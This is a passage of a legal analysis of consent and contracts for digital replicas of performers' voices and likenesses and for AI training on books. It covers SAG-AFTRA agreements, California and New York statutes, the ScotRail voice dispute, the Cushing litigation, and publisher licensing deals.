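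Pay depends on the work the replica replaces. If a studio hires an actor for one day and uses the replica in scenes that would have taken four more, it owes four more days' pay. The studio estimates the number of days itself, in good faith. If it wants to use the replica in another film, the studio and the actor must bargain over pay, with a minimum of one day's pay at the union rate. Very well-paid actors on special contracts receive nothing extra for either use.

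An actor who proves in arbitration that a studio violated the consent rule can recover only money. The arbitrator cannot order the studio to remove the replica.

### Fine print and scans from before the deal

Some actors had already signed contracts that let a studio use their "simulated likeness and voice". In its member bulletin *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), SAG-AFTRA maintained that such wording is void wherever it conflicts with the collective agreement, and that a studio has no valid consent unless it followed the agreement's procedure. The union also said that studios must get informed consent for any new use of a scan made on an earlier project.

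The first claim has a basis in American labour law. In *J.I. Case Co. v. NLRB* (1944), a manufacturer had signed one-year contracts with most of its workers before they chose a union, and then refused to bargain over anything those contracts covered. The Supreme Court held that individual contracts could not restrict what the union negotiated or take away what a collective agreement gave the workers. The ruling applied even though the workers had signed first, apparently without pressure.

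This is an unusual way for consent to lose its force. Even a clear clause that the actor understood gives way, because the union has authority to bargain over the subject. The argument works only if the collective agreement covers the use.

The union's claim about old scans goes somewhat further than the agreement. The rules on employment-based replicas refer to replicas created under the new scanning procedure, and a scan from early 2023 was not created that way. The rule on digitally altering a performance applies only to actors whose contracts date from after the new terms took effect. The rule on independently created replicas is more useful because it depends on when the new film starts shooting. A studio that puts an old scan into a later film without hiring the actor would probably need consent under this rule. It has a better argument that it doesn't need consent if it uses the scan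 only in the film the scan was made for.

The studios' public position in 2023 was roughly consistent with this. That July their negotiating body, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, denied the union's accusation that it wanted to scan background actors for one day's pay and use the scans forever. It said its proposal let a studio use a scan only in the film for which the actor was hired, and that any other use would require consent and a payment. However, the agreement provides that, apart from its explicit terms, it does not "expand or contract any existing rights and obligations", so a studio can argue that it still owns whatever it validly acquired before the agreement.

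### Old recordings in the video game talks

The video game companies and the union bargained over old recordings more openly. The union's strike began in July 2024 and lasted nearly a year. SAG-AFTRA's chart of both sides' proposals (2025) shows that in March 2025 the union wanted the AI rules to cover new uses "regardless of when the underlying performances were rendered", while the companies wanted to cover only performances recorded after the agreement took effect. The union replied that this would make the rules useless, presumably because a company could build replicas from recordings it already had.

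The companies then agreed to cover replicas made from any work done under the union's video game agreement, whenever it was recorded, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025). They offered weaker terms for replicas made from other material, such as a podcast or an audiobook. The performer would have to consent, but there would be no minimum payment, and the rule would protect only people who had worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract in the previous three years. Members ratified the agreement in July 2025, and a law firm's summary, Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), confirms that it has a separate category for replicas made from earlier material outside the agreement. That category would not protect a narrator who retired four years ago if a game company replicated her voice from an old audiobook.

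The consent terms for video games are more detailed than those for film. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025), a language-industry news report, explains that the company must disclose the genre, the size of the role, any sexual or violent content and any slurs. Consent lapses if the use no longer matches the description. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a law firm's summary, adds that within 90 days of the game's release the company must report how it used the replica and calculated the pay. The performer earns one session fee for every 300 generated lines of about ten words each.

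Some games may generate dialogue during play so that a character can answer whatever the player types. The company must disclose that it plans to do this, but its description can't tell the performer what the character will say, because nobody can know that in advance. The union originally wanted consent to this use to expire after five years, but by May 2025 it had accepted that consent could be permanent. Performers can suspend consent to new material during a strike, unless the company has already built the replica into a game for live dialogue.

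### Dubbing, scanning and security from 2026

SAG-AFTRA's members approved a new four-year film and television agreement in June 2026. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), studios will need an actor's consent to dub them into another language with a digital replica, which reverses the 2023 rule. The requirement covers only films that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027, so a studio can still dub a film shot in 2025 this way without asking the actor, even in 2030.

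The change on scanning matters more for old footage. Studios can now build a replica from the ordinary footage of a film, without a separate scan. The 2026 agreement makes clear that such a replica gets the same protection as a scanned one, so a studio can't avoid the consent rules by leaving the actor out of the process. When a studio does ask to scan someone, it must have an "articulable business reason", although it does not have to volunteer the reason. (Members of Equity, the British actors' union, had voted in December 2025 to refuse scans altogether, in a ballot that did not bind them.)

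Studios must also allow only people with a legitimate business need to access replicas, and make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised copying. A studio that sells a replica to another company remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same obligations in writing. This is sensible because film archives often change hands, and a buyer might otherwise claim it had promised the actor nothing.

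Independently created replicas now carry a minimum payment of one day's pay, plus residuals where a live actor would have earned them.

### Training on past performances

Neither film agreement restricts training on past performances. In 2023 the studios promised only to meet the union regularly to "discuss appropriate remuneration, if any" for footage and sound used to train systems that create synthetic performers, AI characters that resemble no identifiable actor. The studios can fulfil this promise without agreeing to pay anything. It extends to work recorded under "any predecessor Agreement", so it covers decades of film.

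A new term in the 2026 agreement requires a studio to "give written notice to the Union" when it licenses performances for AI training. If the union asks, the studio must also meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The notice requirement applies only if an unaffiliated company compensates the studio and the AI system is commercially available to the public. A studio that trains its own model on its own films does not have to give notice under this term. Writers and directors obtained similar terms for their work in 2026, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, an article by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers.

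The words "if any" put actors in a weaker position than the session musicians, under whose agreement labels "shall pay" for new uses. The actors' agreement does not guarantee payment for training.

In video games, the replica rules apply only if people can identify the result as a particular performer. They don't cover a voice produced by training on a thousand actors if it resembles none of them. In March 2025, SAG-AFTRA described its decision not to seek restraints on characters made this way as "a very large accommodation". The union has concentrated on synthesis, where an actor can identify a specific voice or face and the job it replaced.

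### The California and New York laws

These agreements mostly protect people who work under union contracts. The voice actor with the 2012 contract may never have had one, so two state laws matter more to her. California's is the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, usually known by its bill number, AB 2602. New York's is the New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025), section 5-302 of the state's General Obligations Law. Both apply to contracts for personal or professional services, and both cancel a clause only if it meets three conditions:

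1. The clause allows a company to create and use a digital replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
3. Neither a suitable lawyer nor a suitable union represented the person.

The second condition has an exception. CDAS's *California Passes AI Digital Replica Law for Performers* explains that a California clause without a description remains enforceable if the use fits the contract and the "fundamental character of the photography or soundtrack as recorded or performed". A film company could probably rely on this exception to use a replica to redo a muffled line from the script. New York's law has a similar exception.

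Under the third condition, representation by a lawyer counts only if the lawyer negotiated the replica rights in particular and the contract states the commercial terms clearly and conspicuously. Representation by a union counts only if its collective agreement addresses digital replicas, as Daily Journal's *California enacts new protections against digital replicas created by generative artificial intelligence* notes. Union members therefore have to rely on the terms their union negotiated, even if those are less generous than the statute's.

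The two laws treat older contracts differently. California's applies to a "new performance, fixed on or after January 1, 2025", where "fixed" means recorded, regardless of when the contract was signed. A clause from 2012 can therefore be unenforceable for speech generated in 2026, while the company keeps whatever rights it had in a replica performance it recorded in December 2024.

New York's law also took effect in January 2025, but the sentence that voids a clause contains no date and refers only to "a new performance by digital replication". A narrator could argue that applying it to speech generated in 2026 under an older contract is not retroactive, because the performance is new. But New York courts generally presume that a statute does not disturb existing contract rights unless the legislature made that intention clear, so a company has a better chance of defending an old clause in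 New York than in California.

California's legislators considered going further. As introduced, *CA AB2602* also covered clauses that allowed the use of a person's voice and likeness for AI training. An April 2024 draft, *Assembly Bill No. 2602* (2024), would have required written notice by 1 February 2025 that an existing clause was unenforceable. The final law has neither provision. A performer may therefore not know that a clause in their contract is unenforceable, whereas a German novelist is sent a letter.

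### The 2012 contract under the state laws

The company had permission for the synthetic voice only if the 2012 clause allows a digital replica, which it would probably have to argue from the word "edit". But if the clause does allow one, it meets half of the first condition and may be unenforceable, so winning that argument would gain the company little here.

The company has a better argument about the other half, whether the replica does work the actor "would otherwise have performed in person". If the company uses her voice for an audiobook that it would have hired her to read, the replica clearly does such work. But the company also wants to sell the voice to other businesses, and some of them might never have paid for a human narrator. A game that answers players in her voice at any hour does something no narrator could do. In the March 2025 chart, SAG-AFTRA itself described this kind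 of live generation as a function "that actors cannot perform traditionally". The union was arguing for extra pay, but a company could use the same observation to argue that the statute doesn't cover the use.

Courts would do better to ask whether the replica does the kind of work the performer sells. Otherwise, a company could weaken her protection by using her voice for more work than any person could do.

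The contract does not mention replicas, so it does not describe their intended uses. The company might rely on the exception if it used the voice only to replace a few damaged words in the original audiobooks. Using the voice for new books would be much harder to justify, since the contract concerns "the Recordings", and using it for political advertisements would be harder still.

If the actor had no lawyer or union in 2012, the third condition is met. Even a lawyer who negotiated her fee would probably not count, because hardly anyone negotiated replica rights for audiobook narrators then. In California, the clause would therefore be unenforceable for most of the company's intended uses of the synthetic voice. In New York, she would first have to show that the law applies to a contract from 2012.

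Both laws leave the rest of the contract in force, so the company can keep selling the original audiobooks. Neither law stops it from training on her 20 hours, because both regulate replicas, not training.

Cancelling the clause removes the company's defence of consent, but it does not by itself make the synthetic voice illegal. She must still show that the company violated one of her rights. In New York, she could rely on the publicity law at issue in the Lovo case.

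### Bargains already paid for

A company that bought a broad clause may object, much as Judge Leval did about old film licences, that these rules take back something it paid for. The objection is strongest for contracts from the early 2020s that expressly mention simulated voices, because the companies knew what they were asking for and some may have paid more to get it.

It is much weaker for a contract from 2012, when neither side was thinking about replicas. The video game talks give some idea of what replica rights cost when both sides know about them. In March 2025 the companies offered at least ten times the minimum rate for "Negotiated Use Rights", which would let them use a replica for any purpose the performer agreed to. The union rejected the offer as too broad and too cheap. Audiobook fees are not directly comparable, but if companies were willing to pay at least ten times the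 minimum for open-ended replica rights, an ordinary narration fee from 2012 probably did not cover them.

The usual reply to the objection is that performers had too little bargaining power and too little information. Weak bargaining power alone would also justify cancelling the low fee and most other terms in a freelancer's contract, so the lack of information explains the laws better. A narrator who doesn't know that a company can copy her voice cannot refuse or ask for more money. But the laws do not require this information in every case. A clause with no specific description of how the replica will be used is still enforceable if the performer's lawyer negotiated the replica rights and the commercial terms are clear. Legislators apparently thought that a good adviser could make up for a vague clause, so they cancelled only the vague clauses signed by performers without one.

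The US Constitution also limits how far a state may interfere with existing contracts. In *Sveen v. Melin* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a Minnesota law that cancelled a former spouse's place as the beneficiary of a life insurance policy, even where the policy was older than the law. The Court considered how much the law undermined the original bargain, whether it upset reasonable expectations, and whether the person affected could easily restore the old arrangement. A policyholder could restore it by sending in a form. A company with a cancelled replica clause would find this harder, because the performer would have to agree to a new clause and might refuse or ask for a high price. On the other two points, California's law looks fairly safe from challenge when applied to a contract like the actor's, because it leaves the main bargain alone and few companies in 2012 can have expected to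 sell synthetic narrators.

The practical burden of getting new consent is also fairly small, because a company that wants to clone one narrator has to find only that narrator, not everyone in its archive. If the narrator has died, the company can approach whoever holds her rights. The 2023 film agreement lets the union give consent when nobody can find an actor's representative.

A separate objection to collective agreements is that they can limit what even a well-informed actor may sell. An actor who wants to license her replica for every future film in exchange for a larger fee today generally cannot do so when a studio hires her. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that only 19.25% of ballots were returned in the 2026 vote, so about 18% of eligible members approved terms that bind everyone.

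The best defence of this restriction is that one actor's consent affects the others. If studios could ask for replica rights at hiring, actors who agreed would have an advantage over those who refused, and before long nearly everyone might have to agree. Banning the request at hiring protects actors who want to refuse, though it somewhat disadvantages those who would agree. It also makes members depend on how well the union bargains. In 1960 the guild gave up payments on older films to win residuals on new ones, and many of the actors who lost most could no longer benefit from the new residuals.

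## Equity, Pact and performers' consent in Britain

British performers have much less protection against replica clauses than American performers do. No British statute invalidates vague replica clauses, and in June 2026 the main agreement between the actors' union Equity and Pact, the trade body for film and television producers, still had no terms on AI. A performer with an old contract has to rely on its wording and on rights that Parliament designed for recordings.

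### Rights in a performance but not in a voice

The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives performers rights that are separate from copyright in the script or the recording. A company needs a performer's consent to record a live performance, copy the recording or distribute the copies. Reading a book aloud counts as a performance, so an audiobook narrator has these rights. The rights also cover performances given before the Act. In *Tyburn Film Productions Limited v Broughton & Others*, the High Court judge Kaye (2023) noted that both sides accepted that the Act protects a performance in a 1977 film, and that copying a "substantial part" of it without consent infringes the performer's rights.

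The Act gives nobody a right in their face or voice as such, but a celebrity can sue for passing off if a trader misleads customers into thinking that the celebrity endorsed a product. Rihanna won such a case over a T-shirt. Jennifer Cass, a lawyer at Dentons, therefore slightly overstated the position when she told BBC News' *Stop using my voice* that "there is no protection for image and voice in the UK". Still, passing off is little use to a narrator whose name the public doesn't know, particularly if the company sells her voice under an invented name.

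A British performer therefore has a better claim over the copies a company makes for training than over the speech its model produces. New York law roughly reverses this, since Lovo's voice actors could rely on a statute that protects their voices. Even the claim over copying is limited, because the three seconds needed to clone a voice may not be a substantial part of a 20-hour performance. Performers can also assign their rights, and many standard contracts take all of them in perpetuity. After that, the performer has to rely on the contract or data-protection law for any limit on how the company copies the recordings.

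### The voice on ScotRail's trains

In 2021 Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice actor heard in advertisements for Apple and B&Q, recorded scripts for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish text-to-speech company. Two years later a friend sent her a link to ReadSpeaker's website, which used a picture of a red-haired woman in a glen to advertise a synthetic Scottish voice called Iona. Potter recognised the voice as her own. In May 2025 ScotRail, the state-owned train operator, introduced Iona as an announcer on some of its trains.

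Brady reports in *AI stole my voice*, for the radio station LBC, that Potter had signed on "standard terms", which gave ReadSpeaker her rights in the recordings. Potter argues that she could not have consented to AI uses because the technology did not exist in its current form. She also says she was told the work was for accessibility and e-learning software. Sky News' *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice* (2025) describes correspondence in which ReadSpeaker appeared to assure her agents that it "would never sell them (the recordings) to anybody else". ReadSpeaker told Sky that it had a "very clear contract" allowing it to "use... synthesised voices for businesses and organisations".

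If ReadSpeaker quoted the contract fairly, Potter's argument about timing is probably her weakest. The contract mentions synthesised voices, and ReadSpeaker was already making them. Potter told LBC she understood the work to be for cases "where text needed spoken out and there couldn't be a voiceover". That sounds like text-to-speech, so she seems to have accepted that software would speak words she had never read.

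Her argument about purpose is better. Reading a web page to someone who cannot see it doesn't take work from a voice actor, but announcing trains does. However, "businesses and organisations" has no such limit, and ScotRail is plainly one of them. The correspondence might narrow the contract, as the Fiverr messages may have done in the Lovo case. But the actors in that case had asked about any other use, while the assurance Sky describes covers only the sale of recordings. ReadSpeaker can answer that it kept the recordings and sold access to a voice. Potter's agents could still reasonably have understood the promise more broadly, since a voice actor's main fear about a sale is that strangers will use her voice.

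The contract also excludes pornography, according to Mathilde Pavis, who leads Potter's legal team. This could hurt Potter's case, because a judge may infer that the parties considered how her voice might be used and excluded only pornography.

In February 2025, Pavis complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator. The ICO replied that it had no jurisdiction, since ReadSpeaker was in Sweden and had no customers using the voice in Britain. ScotRail then became a British customer for the voice. When Potter objected, ScotRail told her to take the matter up with ReadSpeaker, and ReadSpeaker said it had already addressed her concerns "several times".

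Publicity achieved more than the complaint had. The dispute reached Scotland's First Minister in June, and ScotRail launched a replacement in December. Russell reports in *ScotRail has new AI announcer after 'stolen voice' row* that the new voice belongs to Vannessa Sloan, a ScotRail employee who recorded words, sounds and station names in 18 studio sessions. ScotRail called the system "ethically produced" and planned to replace Iona completely during 2026. ReadSpeaker was still offering Iona for sale. No court has interpreted Potter's contract.

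Liam Budd of Equity told Sky that it was "extremely exploitative" to make replicas under contracts that predate generative AI or "were not drafted explicitly for this purpose". Potter's contract fits the second description better than the first, because it was recent enough to mention synthesis but apparently not specific enough for her to know that her voice might be used for train announcements.

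### Peter Cushing's contracts

ScotRail had promised Potter nothing, so even a clear breach by ReadSpeaker might not have given her a claim against the train operator. British courts have examined a similar problem in a dispute over Peter Cushing, who played Grand Moff Tarkin in the first *Star Wars* film and died in 1994. The makers of *Rogue One* (2016) brought Tarkin back by filming another actor, Guy Henry, and digitally altering him to look like Cushing.

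The film-makers relied first on the original film contract. In 1976 Cushing's company had let the producers use "reproductions of the artist's physical likeness" and recordings taken from his performance. The producers could also make further recordings of the performance and exploit them to promote the film "or otherwise as the company may desire". The film-makers argued that these terms were broad enough to cover *Rogue One*. Tyburn Film Productions, which had its own contract with Cushing, replied that the definitions in the 1976 contract limited it to the first film.

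Kaye thought both readings were credible and left the choice for a trial. She thought it unlikely that the parties had contemplated such large advances in computer imagery, even though *Star Wars* was at the forefront of them. The wording comes closer to permitting a replica than anything in the voice actor's 2012 contract, because it mentions the film actor's likeness and not just recordings. Still, it fits a poster or a toy better than a new speaking part acted by someone else.

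Mitcheson (2024), in *Lunak Heavy Industries (UK) Ltd v Tyburn Film Productions Ltd*, explains that the film-makers believed they needed no permission, because of the old contract and the nature of the special effects. They nevertheless signed an agreement with Cushing's executors in February 2016, after the agency representing his estate contacted them, and so did not test that belief. Kaye puts the price at about £28,000, for a film that took more than $1 billion at the box office. The low price makes sense if the film-makers thought they were only removing a doubtful objection.

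Tyburn's contract was much more explicit about technology. Tyburn hired Cushing in August 1993 for a television film, *A Heritage of Horror*, when he was terminally ill and might not live to finish it. He agreed that Tyburn could complete his performance with doubles, make-up, old footage, computer-generated imagery and "any processes or techniques which may hereafter be created, discovered or invented". This permission covered only that film. Tyburn never made it, and Cushing had promised that in that case he would not let anyone else recreate him by the same methods without Tyburn's consent, and would bind his executors to the promise.

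Cushing had therefore considered digital re-creation and agreed to a veto over it, but the veto belonged to Tyburn, a production company. Tyburn could grant or withhold consent "at our sole and absolute discretion", and nothing in the 1993 letter required it to decide as Cushing would have wished.

Tyburn sued the executors for breaking the promise, and those claims settled in 2022 and 2024. It also sued Cushing's agency for inducing the breach. Its only claim against the film-makers was for unjust enrichment, which lets a claimant recover a benefit that someone else unjustly gained at the claimant's expense. Tyburn said it had spent about £250,000 on the television film and had lost the chance to be "first out of the gate" with a posthumous Cushing performance.

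Kaye and Mitcheson both thought this area of law too unsettled to dismiss the claim without a trial. The Court of Appeal disagreed on 18 December 2025 in *Lunak Heavy Industries (UK) Limited & Anor v Tyburn Film Productions Limited* (Carr, Birss and Zacaroli, 2025). The court assumed that the film-makers had benefited and that the benefit was unjust, and asked only whether the benefit came at Tyburn's expense.

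Tyburn had acquired two rights in 1993, one to recreate Cushing in its own film and one to stop him from letting others do so. The film-makers had instead used rights in Cushing's performance and image that belonged to his estate, so nothing had passed from Tyburn to them. Tyburn also argued that the 1993 and 2016 agreements were parts of a coordinated series. The judges answered that the agreements were 23 years apart, that Tyburn had received rights in 1993 rather than given anything up, and that the executors had at most broken a promise.

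Carr and colleagues pointed out that the law already allows a claim against an outsider in such cases, for inducing breach of contract, but Tyburn had not brought one against the film-makers. It might well have failed. Jenkins (2026), in *Help us UK Supreme Court, you're our only hope (for digital replicas)*, notes that such a claim would probably have required more proof of what the film-makers knew, and the executors had guaranteed in 2016 that nobody else's consent was needed. The UK Supreme Court refused Tyburn permission to appeal on 6 May 2026 (*Lunak Heavy Industries (UK) Ltd and another v Tyburn Film Productions Limited*, 2026), so the case ended without a ruling on what the 1976 contract allowed.

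A contractual limit on replicas mainly binds the company that agreed to it. Performers will find it hard to enforce the limit against a customer who buys the resulting product in good faith. They can improve their position by telling likely buyers about the limit early, because a buyer who knows about it and still persuades the company to break it may be liable.

Parliament could instead create a property right in a person's likeness, which the owner could enforce against anyone. Jenkins notes that the government has made digital replicas a priority area. But such a right would help Potter only if she could not sign it away in standard terms along with her other rights. That is a good reason to forbid outright assignment, as the U.S. Copyright Office has proposed.

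### Recordings from before December 1996

The Cushing case also raised a point about old recordings that could affect far more performers. Regulations that took effect on 1 December 1996 gave performers new rights. But if a performer had already authorised someone to copy a recording, any new right "in relation to that copy" went to that person, unless the two had agreed otherwise.

The *Rogue One* film-makers argued that this exception gave them the rights they needed. Kaye discusses two legal textbooks with a much narrower reading, in which the authorised person may distribute the existing copy but may not make new ones. She did not choose between the readings, though she thought the words "that copy" implied some limit.

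On the narrow reading, a company with a radio play from 1985 could not rely on the exception to make training copies and would have to find the actors' consent in their contracts, which may be as vague as the one from 1976. On the wide reading, an actor who authorised one master tape in 1985 may have lost control of every later use of it. The narrow reading fits the wording better, and it seems odd for a regulation to give performers new rights and immediately transfer most of them to producers.

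### Asking companies what they hold

Unlike Potter, most performers who suspect that a model has trained on their work do not know which company has their recordings. In October 2025 Equity announced that it would help members make subject access requests in large numbers. These are legal demands to see the personal data an organisation holds about the person asking. Equity hoped the requests would also push technology companies and producers towards collective agreements on AI.

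To make a request, an actor writes to the company, proves who she is if asked, and describes what she is looking for. The company must normally reply within a month, free of charge, but can take up to two more months if the request is complicated. It must confirm whether it is using her data and give her a copy. It must also explain why it is using the data, where they came from, how long it will keep them and who has received them.

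The list of recipients may be the most useful part for someone in Potter's position, because it could identify customers before they launch a product, while a warning might still change their minds. The stated purpose is useful too, because a company that admits it used audiobook files "to develop speech models" has given the narrator evidence she would otherwise need a lawsuit to obtain.

She would learn much less from the request if the model was trained on material from the internet. The developer may have millions of audio files labelled only by number, and can say it cannot tell which are hers. She could send a sample of her voice, and the developer could use a speaker encoder to look for matches. But the law requires only a reasonable and proportionate search, and it is unclear whether that includes running voice recognition over an entire training set.

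A reply that the company holds none of her data is also ambiguous. The company may never have had her recordings, may have deleted them after training, or may take the view that a model's parameters are not personal data. Even a full reply cannot show how much her recordings changed the model, because the developer usually doesn't know. It also doesn't settle whether she consented, which depends on her contract and on data-protection tests.

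Equity's plan also has a tactical weakness. A company can refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded", and the ICO's guidance gives the example of someone who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. Even if thousands of actors each genuinely want to see their data, companies would have grounds to refuse their requests if the union offered to call them off in exchange for a deal. Equity would do better to use the replies as evidence in bargaining than to threaten companies with the cost of replying.

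### The scanning ballot and the talks with Pact

Equity's other source of pressure is its members' willingness to refuse work. In December 2025 it asked members in film and television whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure adequate AI protections. Turnout was 75%, and IBC, a broadcasting trade publication, reports that 99.6% of those voting said yes. So about three-quarters of eligible members said they would refuse, while about 18% of eligible SAG-AFTRA members voted for the 2026 American agreement.

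The comparison makes Equity's position look somewhat stronger than it was, because its ballot was only indicative. Members who voted yes expressed a willingness to act, but the vote did not commit them to it. Equity needs a formal ballot under British trade union law before it can call on actors to refuse scans that their contracts require. Without one, producers could sue the union for inducing breach of contract, a kind of claim that Tyburn did not bring against the makers of *Rogue One*. An actor who has not yet signed can refuse a scanning clause without a ballot, but she may lose the part.

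Pact responded to the vote with an improved offer, according to an Equity statement in The Canary's *Equity congratulates SAG-AFTRA and says AI standards must become UK benchmark* (2026). The statement does not give its terms but makes clear that Equity wanted more, namely the protections in the 2026 American agreement. In June, Equity's general secretary, Paul Fleming, hoped that the talks were in their "closing weeks".

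Producers would struggle to argue that these terms are unworkable, since the large American studios have accepted them. Pact may have a different reason to hesitate. Fleming said that if American standards were acceptable on AI, Equity would expect equivalent royalties wherever British terms were worse. Producers who accept American standards on AI may find it harder to refuse them on royalties, which could cost much more.

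Equity has already reached a deal with a smaller group of producers. *AI and the Creative Industries*, a note by Wiggin, the law firm that acted for the *Rogue One* film-makers, reports that Equity members approved an agreement covering programmes for S4C, the Welsh-language broadcaster. Equity calls it one of the first collective agreements in Britain with specific protections on AI in television.

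An agreement with Pact along American lines would give actors some control over replicas made from old footage. It would not help Potter, because a company like ReadSpeaker, which sells software and does not make films, would have no reason to sign.

### Permission from a parent

The performers discussed so far could read the contracts they signed, but young children may not be able to. In June 2026 the Agents of Young Performers Association published an open letter about AI clauses in contracts for child voice actors. *UK Agents Condemn AI Clauses in Contracts for Child Voice Actors* (Knapp, 2026) reports that more than 900 people signed it. In the letter, the association accuses a major studio of refusing to remove such a clause from its contracts for a long-running animated series. It argues that a child's voice should not become "a permanent commercial asset" before the child is old enough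 to decide.

The studio probably wants a replica because a child can voice a young cartoon character for only a few years before their voice changes, and a replica would keep the character's voice the same for decades. Parents may think they have good reasons to sign, since the role could pay for an education and the studio may hire another child if they object.

Parents routinely give permission for their children, including for work. Under English law, an employment contract generally binds a child if it benefits the child overall. Courts have extended this rule beyond ordinary jobs. In *Chaplin v Leslie Frewin* (1966), a majority of the Court of Appeal held Charlie Chaplin's son Michael to a contract for his memoirs that he had signed as a minor, because it was for his benefit. A studio could similarly argue that a well-paid part in a famous series benefits a child even with an AI clause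 attached.

That argument hides a problem by treating the contract as a single package. The child benefits from the acting job while her parents are still responsible for her, but much of the replica's use may come later, when she is an adult with her own opinions about what her childhood voice should be used to sell. Parents can watch a recording session and stop it, but when they agree to a permanent replica clause, they are deciding for the adult their child will become, whose views they cannot yet know.

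Cushing's executors also gave permission for someone else, but they had his long career and his own contracts to guide them, while a seven-year-old's parents have no such evidence. The parents' permission should cover the current series and lapse when the child turns 18, unless the performer renews it. The studio would keep the episodes it had already made and lose only the power to generate new ones without asking the performer. If the character is still popular by then, the studio should be able to afford the fee.

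## Publishing contracts and open licences for books and articles

Film and voice companies mostly want to use old recordings in their own products, whereas publishers are more likely to sell AI developers access to books and articles that other people wrote. A publisher can sell permission to train on a book only if the author gave it that right, and few contracts signed before 2023 mention training. HarperCollins asked its authors before licensing their books, while Taylor & Francis licensed its catalogue without asking. American judges may decide that developers don't need anyone's permission, which would make the wording of these contracts much less important.

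### The usual clauses in a book contract

Novelists and popular historians normally sign a trade contract, which leaves the copyright with the author and licenses the publisher to publish the book in certain formats. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, argues in *AI Licensing for Authors* that none of the standard clauses cover AI training, because training is not a format, a market or a way of distributing books.

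The right to publish "in book form" helps publishers least. In the Rosetta case those words probably did not cover e-books, so they can hardly cover AI training, in which nobody reads the book. A grant of electronic rights helps a little more, since a developer needs an electronic file. But such a grant normally concerns electronic editions, which are meant for people to read.

Publishers have a better argument from subsidiary rights. These rights let the publisher license other companies to make versions such as translations, serials and abridgements, and the author and publisher share the income. The Guild knows of no contract that lists AI training among them. Some publishers rely on a catch-all for "other electronic" or "other digital" rights, which is meant to cover unlisted uses. The Guild thinks this is wrong because subsidiary rights concern versions that people can read. That is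 probably the better reading, and it resembles Judge Stein's treatment of "other forms of copying" in Vonnegut's contract. Even if the publishers are right, the contract typically requires them to consult the author or get approval before they use the catch-all.

Most trade contracts also have a reservation clause. Judge Leval thought such clauses stated a truism, but they matter more in a contract that grants rights by list, because the author keeps any use the list does not cover. The Authors Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses* now offers wording that expressly reserves training rights to the author. The opening words, "For avoidance of doubt", are a sensible precaution, because without them a publisher could argue that authors who signed older contracts without this wording must have granted the right.

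Academic authors are usually in a weaker position. *What happens when your publisher licenses your work for AI training?* (Authors Alliance, 2024) quotes a typical agreement in which the author transfers the whole copyright "in all forms and media". The publisher then owns the right to copy the work and can license it for training without asking the author. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that generally favours fair use, accepts that publishers can do this. The Authors Guild accepts it as a matter of law but considers licensing without permission unethical. The Guild has also argued that training goes far beyond the original intentions of such agreements, which may be true but is a weak legal argument once the author has given up ownership.

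Publishers do not always hold the rights they think they hold. Authors Alliance points out that in a copyright suit against Georgia State University, the court dropped 16 of 74 claims because Cambridge, Oxford and Sage could not produce documents proving their rights. Some contracts return the rights to the author when a book goes out of print, and American law lets authors end many grants after 35 years. A publisher that licenses 100,000 old titles at once is therefore likely to include some it has no right to license.

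Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo (2026), in *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI*, recall *New York Times Co. v. Tasini* (2001), in which freelance journalists had licensed articles for the printed newspaper and the *Times* passed them on to electronic databases. Under the Copyright Act, a newspaper with no written transfer of rights is presumed to have only the right to print the article in that issue, a revision of that issue or a later issue. The US Supreme Court ruled for the freelancers because a database that offered each article separately was none of these. A training set seems even less similar to a newspaper than such a database.

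### HarperCollins's offer

In November 2024 HarperCollins became the first of the five largest English-language trade publishers to agree an AI training licence. Publishers Weekly (2024) reported that an AI company would pay $5,000 for each book, split equally between author and publisher. Bloomberg identified the company as Microsoft, but HarperCollins did not name it. The three-year licence covered selected older non-fiction, and the company agreed to limit word-for-word reproduction and not to train on pirated material. Each author could accept by signing an addendum to the old contract, or decline. The author's $2,500 would not count against royalties.

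Alice Robb received the offer for a book published in 2018, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books*. Daniel Kibblesmith, who wrote the picture book *Santa's Husband*, posted his offer online with the comment "Abominable" and turned it down.

Literary agents were more divided. Robert Gottlieb of Trident Media Group told Publishers Weekly that he was glad HarperCollins was trying to earn money from AI, but most of his authors were uneasy, partly because they didn't know who the buyer was. He also doubted that the three-year term meant much, since nobody can untrain a model. The term might still stop the buyer from using the book in a new training run after it expires, but an author should probably treat the $2,500 as payment for a permanent use.

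The equal split also drew criticism. The Authors Guild thinks authors should usually receive 75 to 85%, which would be $3,750 to $4,250 of the $5,000. An association of American literary agents reminded its members that an early royalty on e-books had quickly become the industry standard, and feared the same would happen with the equal split.

Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Guild, took the opt-in as an acknowledgement that the right to license training belongs to authors. This reads a little too much into it, because a publisher may ask permission to avoid a dispute even if it thinks it needs none, as the makers of *Rogue One* did with Cushing's executors. HarperCollins also won the *Julie of the Wolves* case over electronic rights, so it knows that a court may read an old contract to cover a newer technology. Still, its practice is useful evidence of how the trade understands these contracts.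 According to Friedman, a writer on the publishing business, the other large trade publishers have so far behaved as though they agree with the Guild.

### Taylor & Francis's deals

Taylor & Francis is a British academic publisher that owns Routledge. In May 2024 its parent company, Informa, disclosed a deal with Microsoft in an update for investors. Authors Alliance puts the price at $10 million. Authors began to hear about the deal in July. Ruth Clemens, a lecturer in English literature, told The Bookseller she had found out "via word of mouth". Authors said nobody had offered them an opt-out or extra payment.

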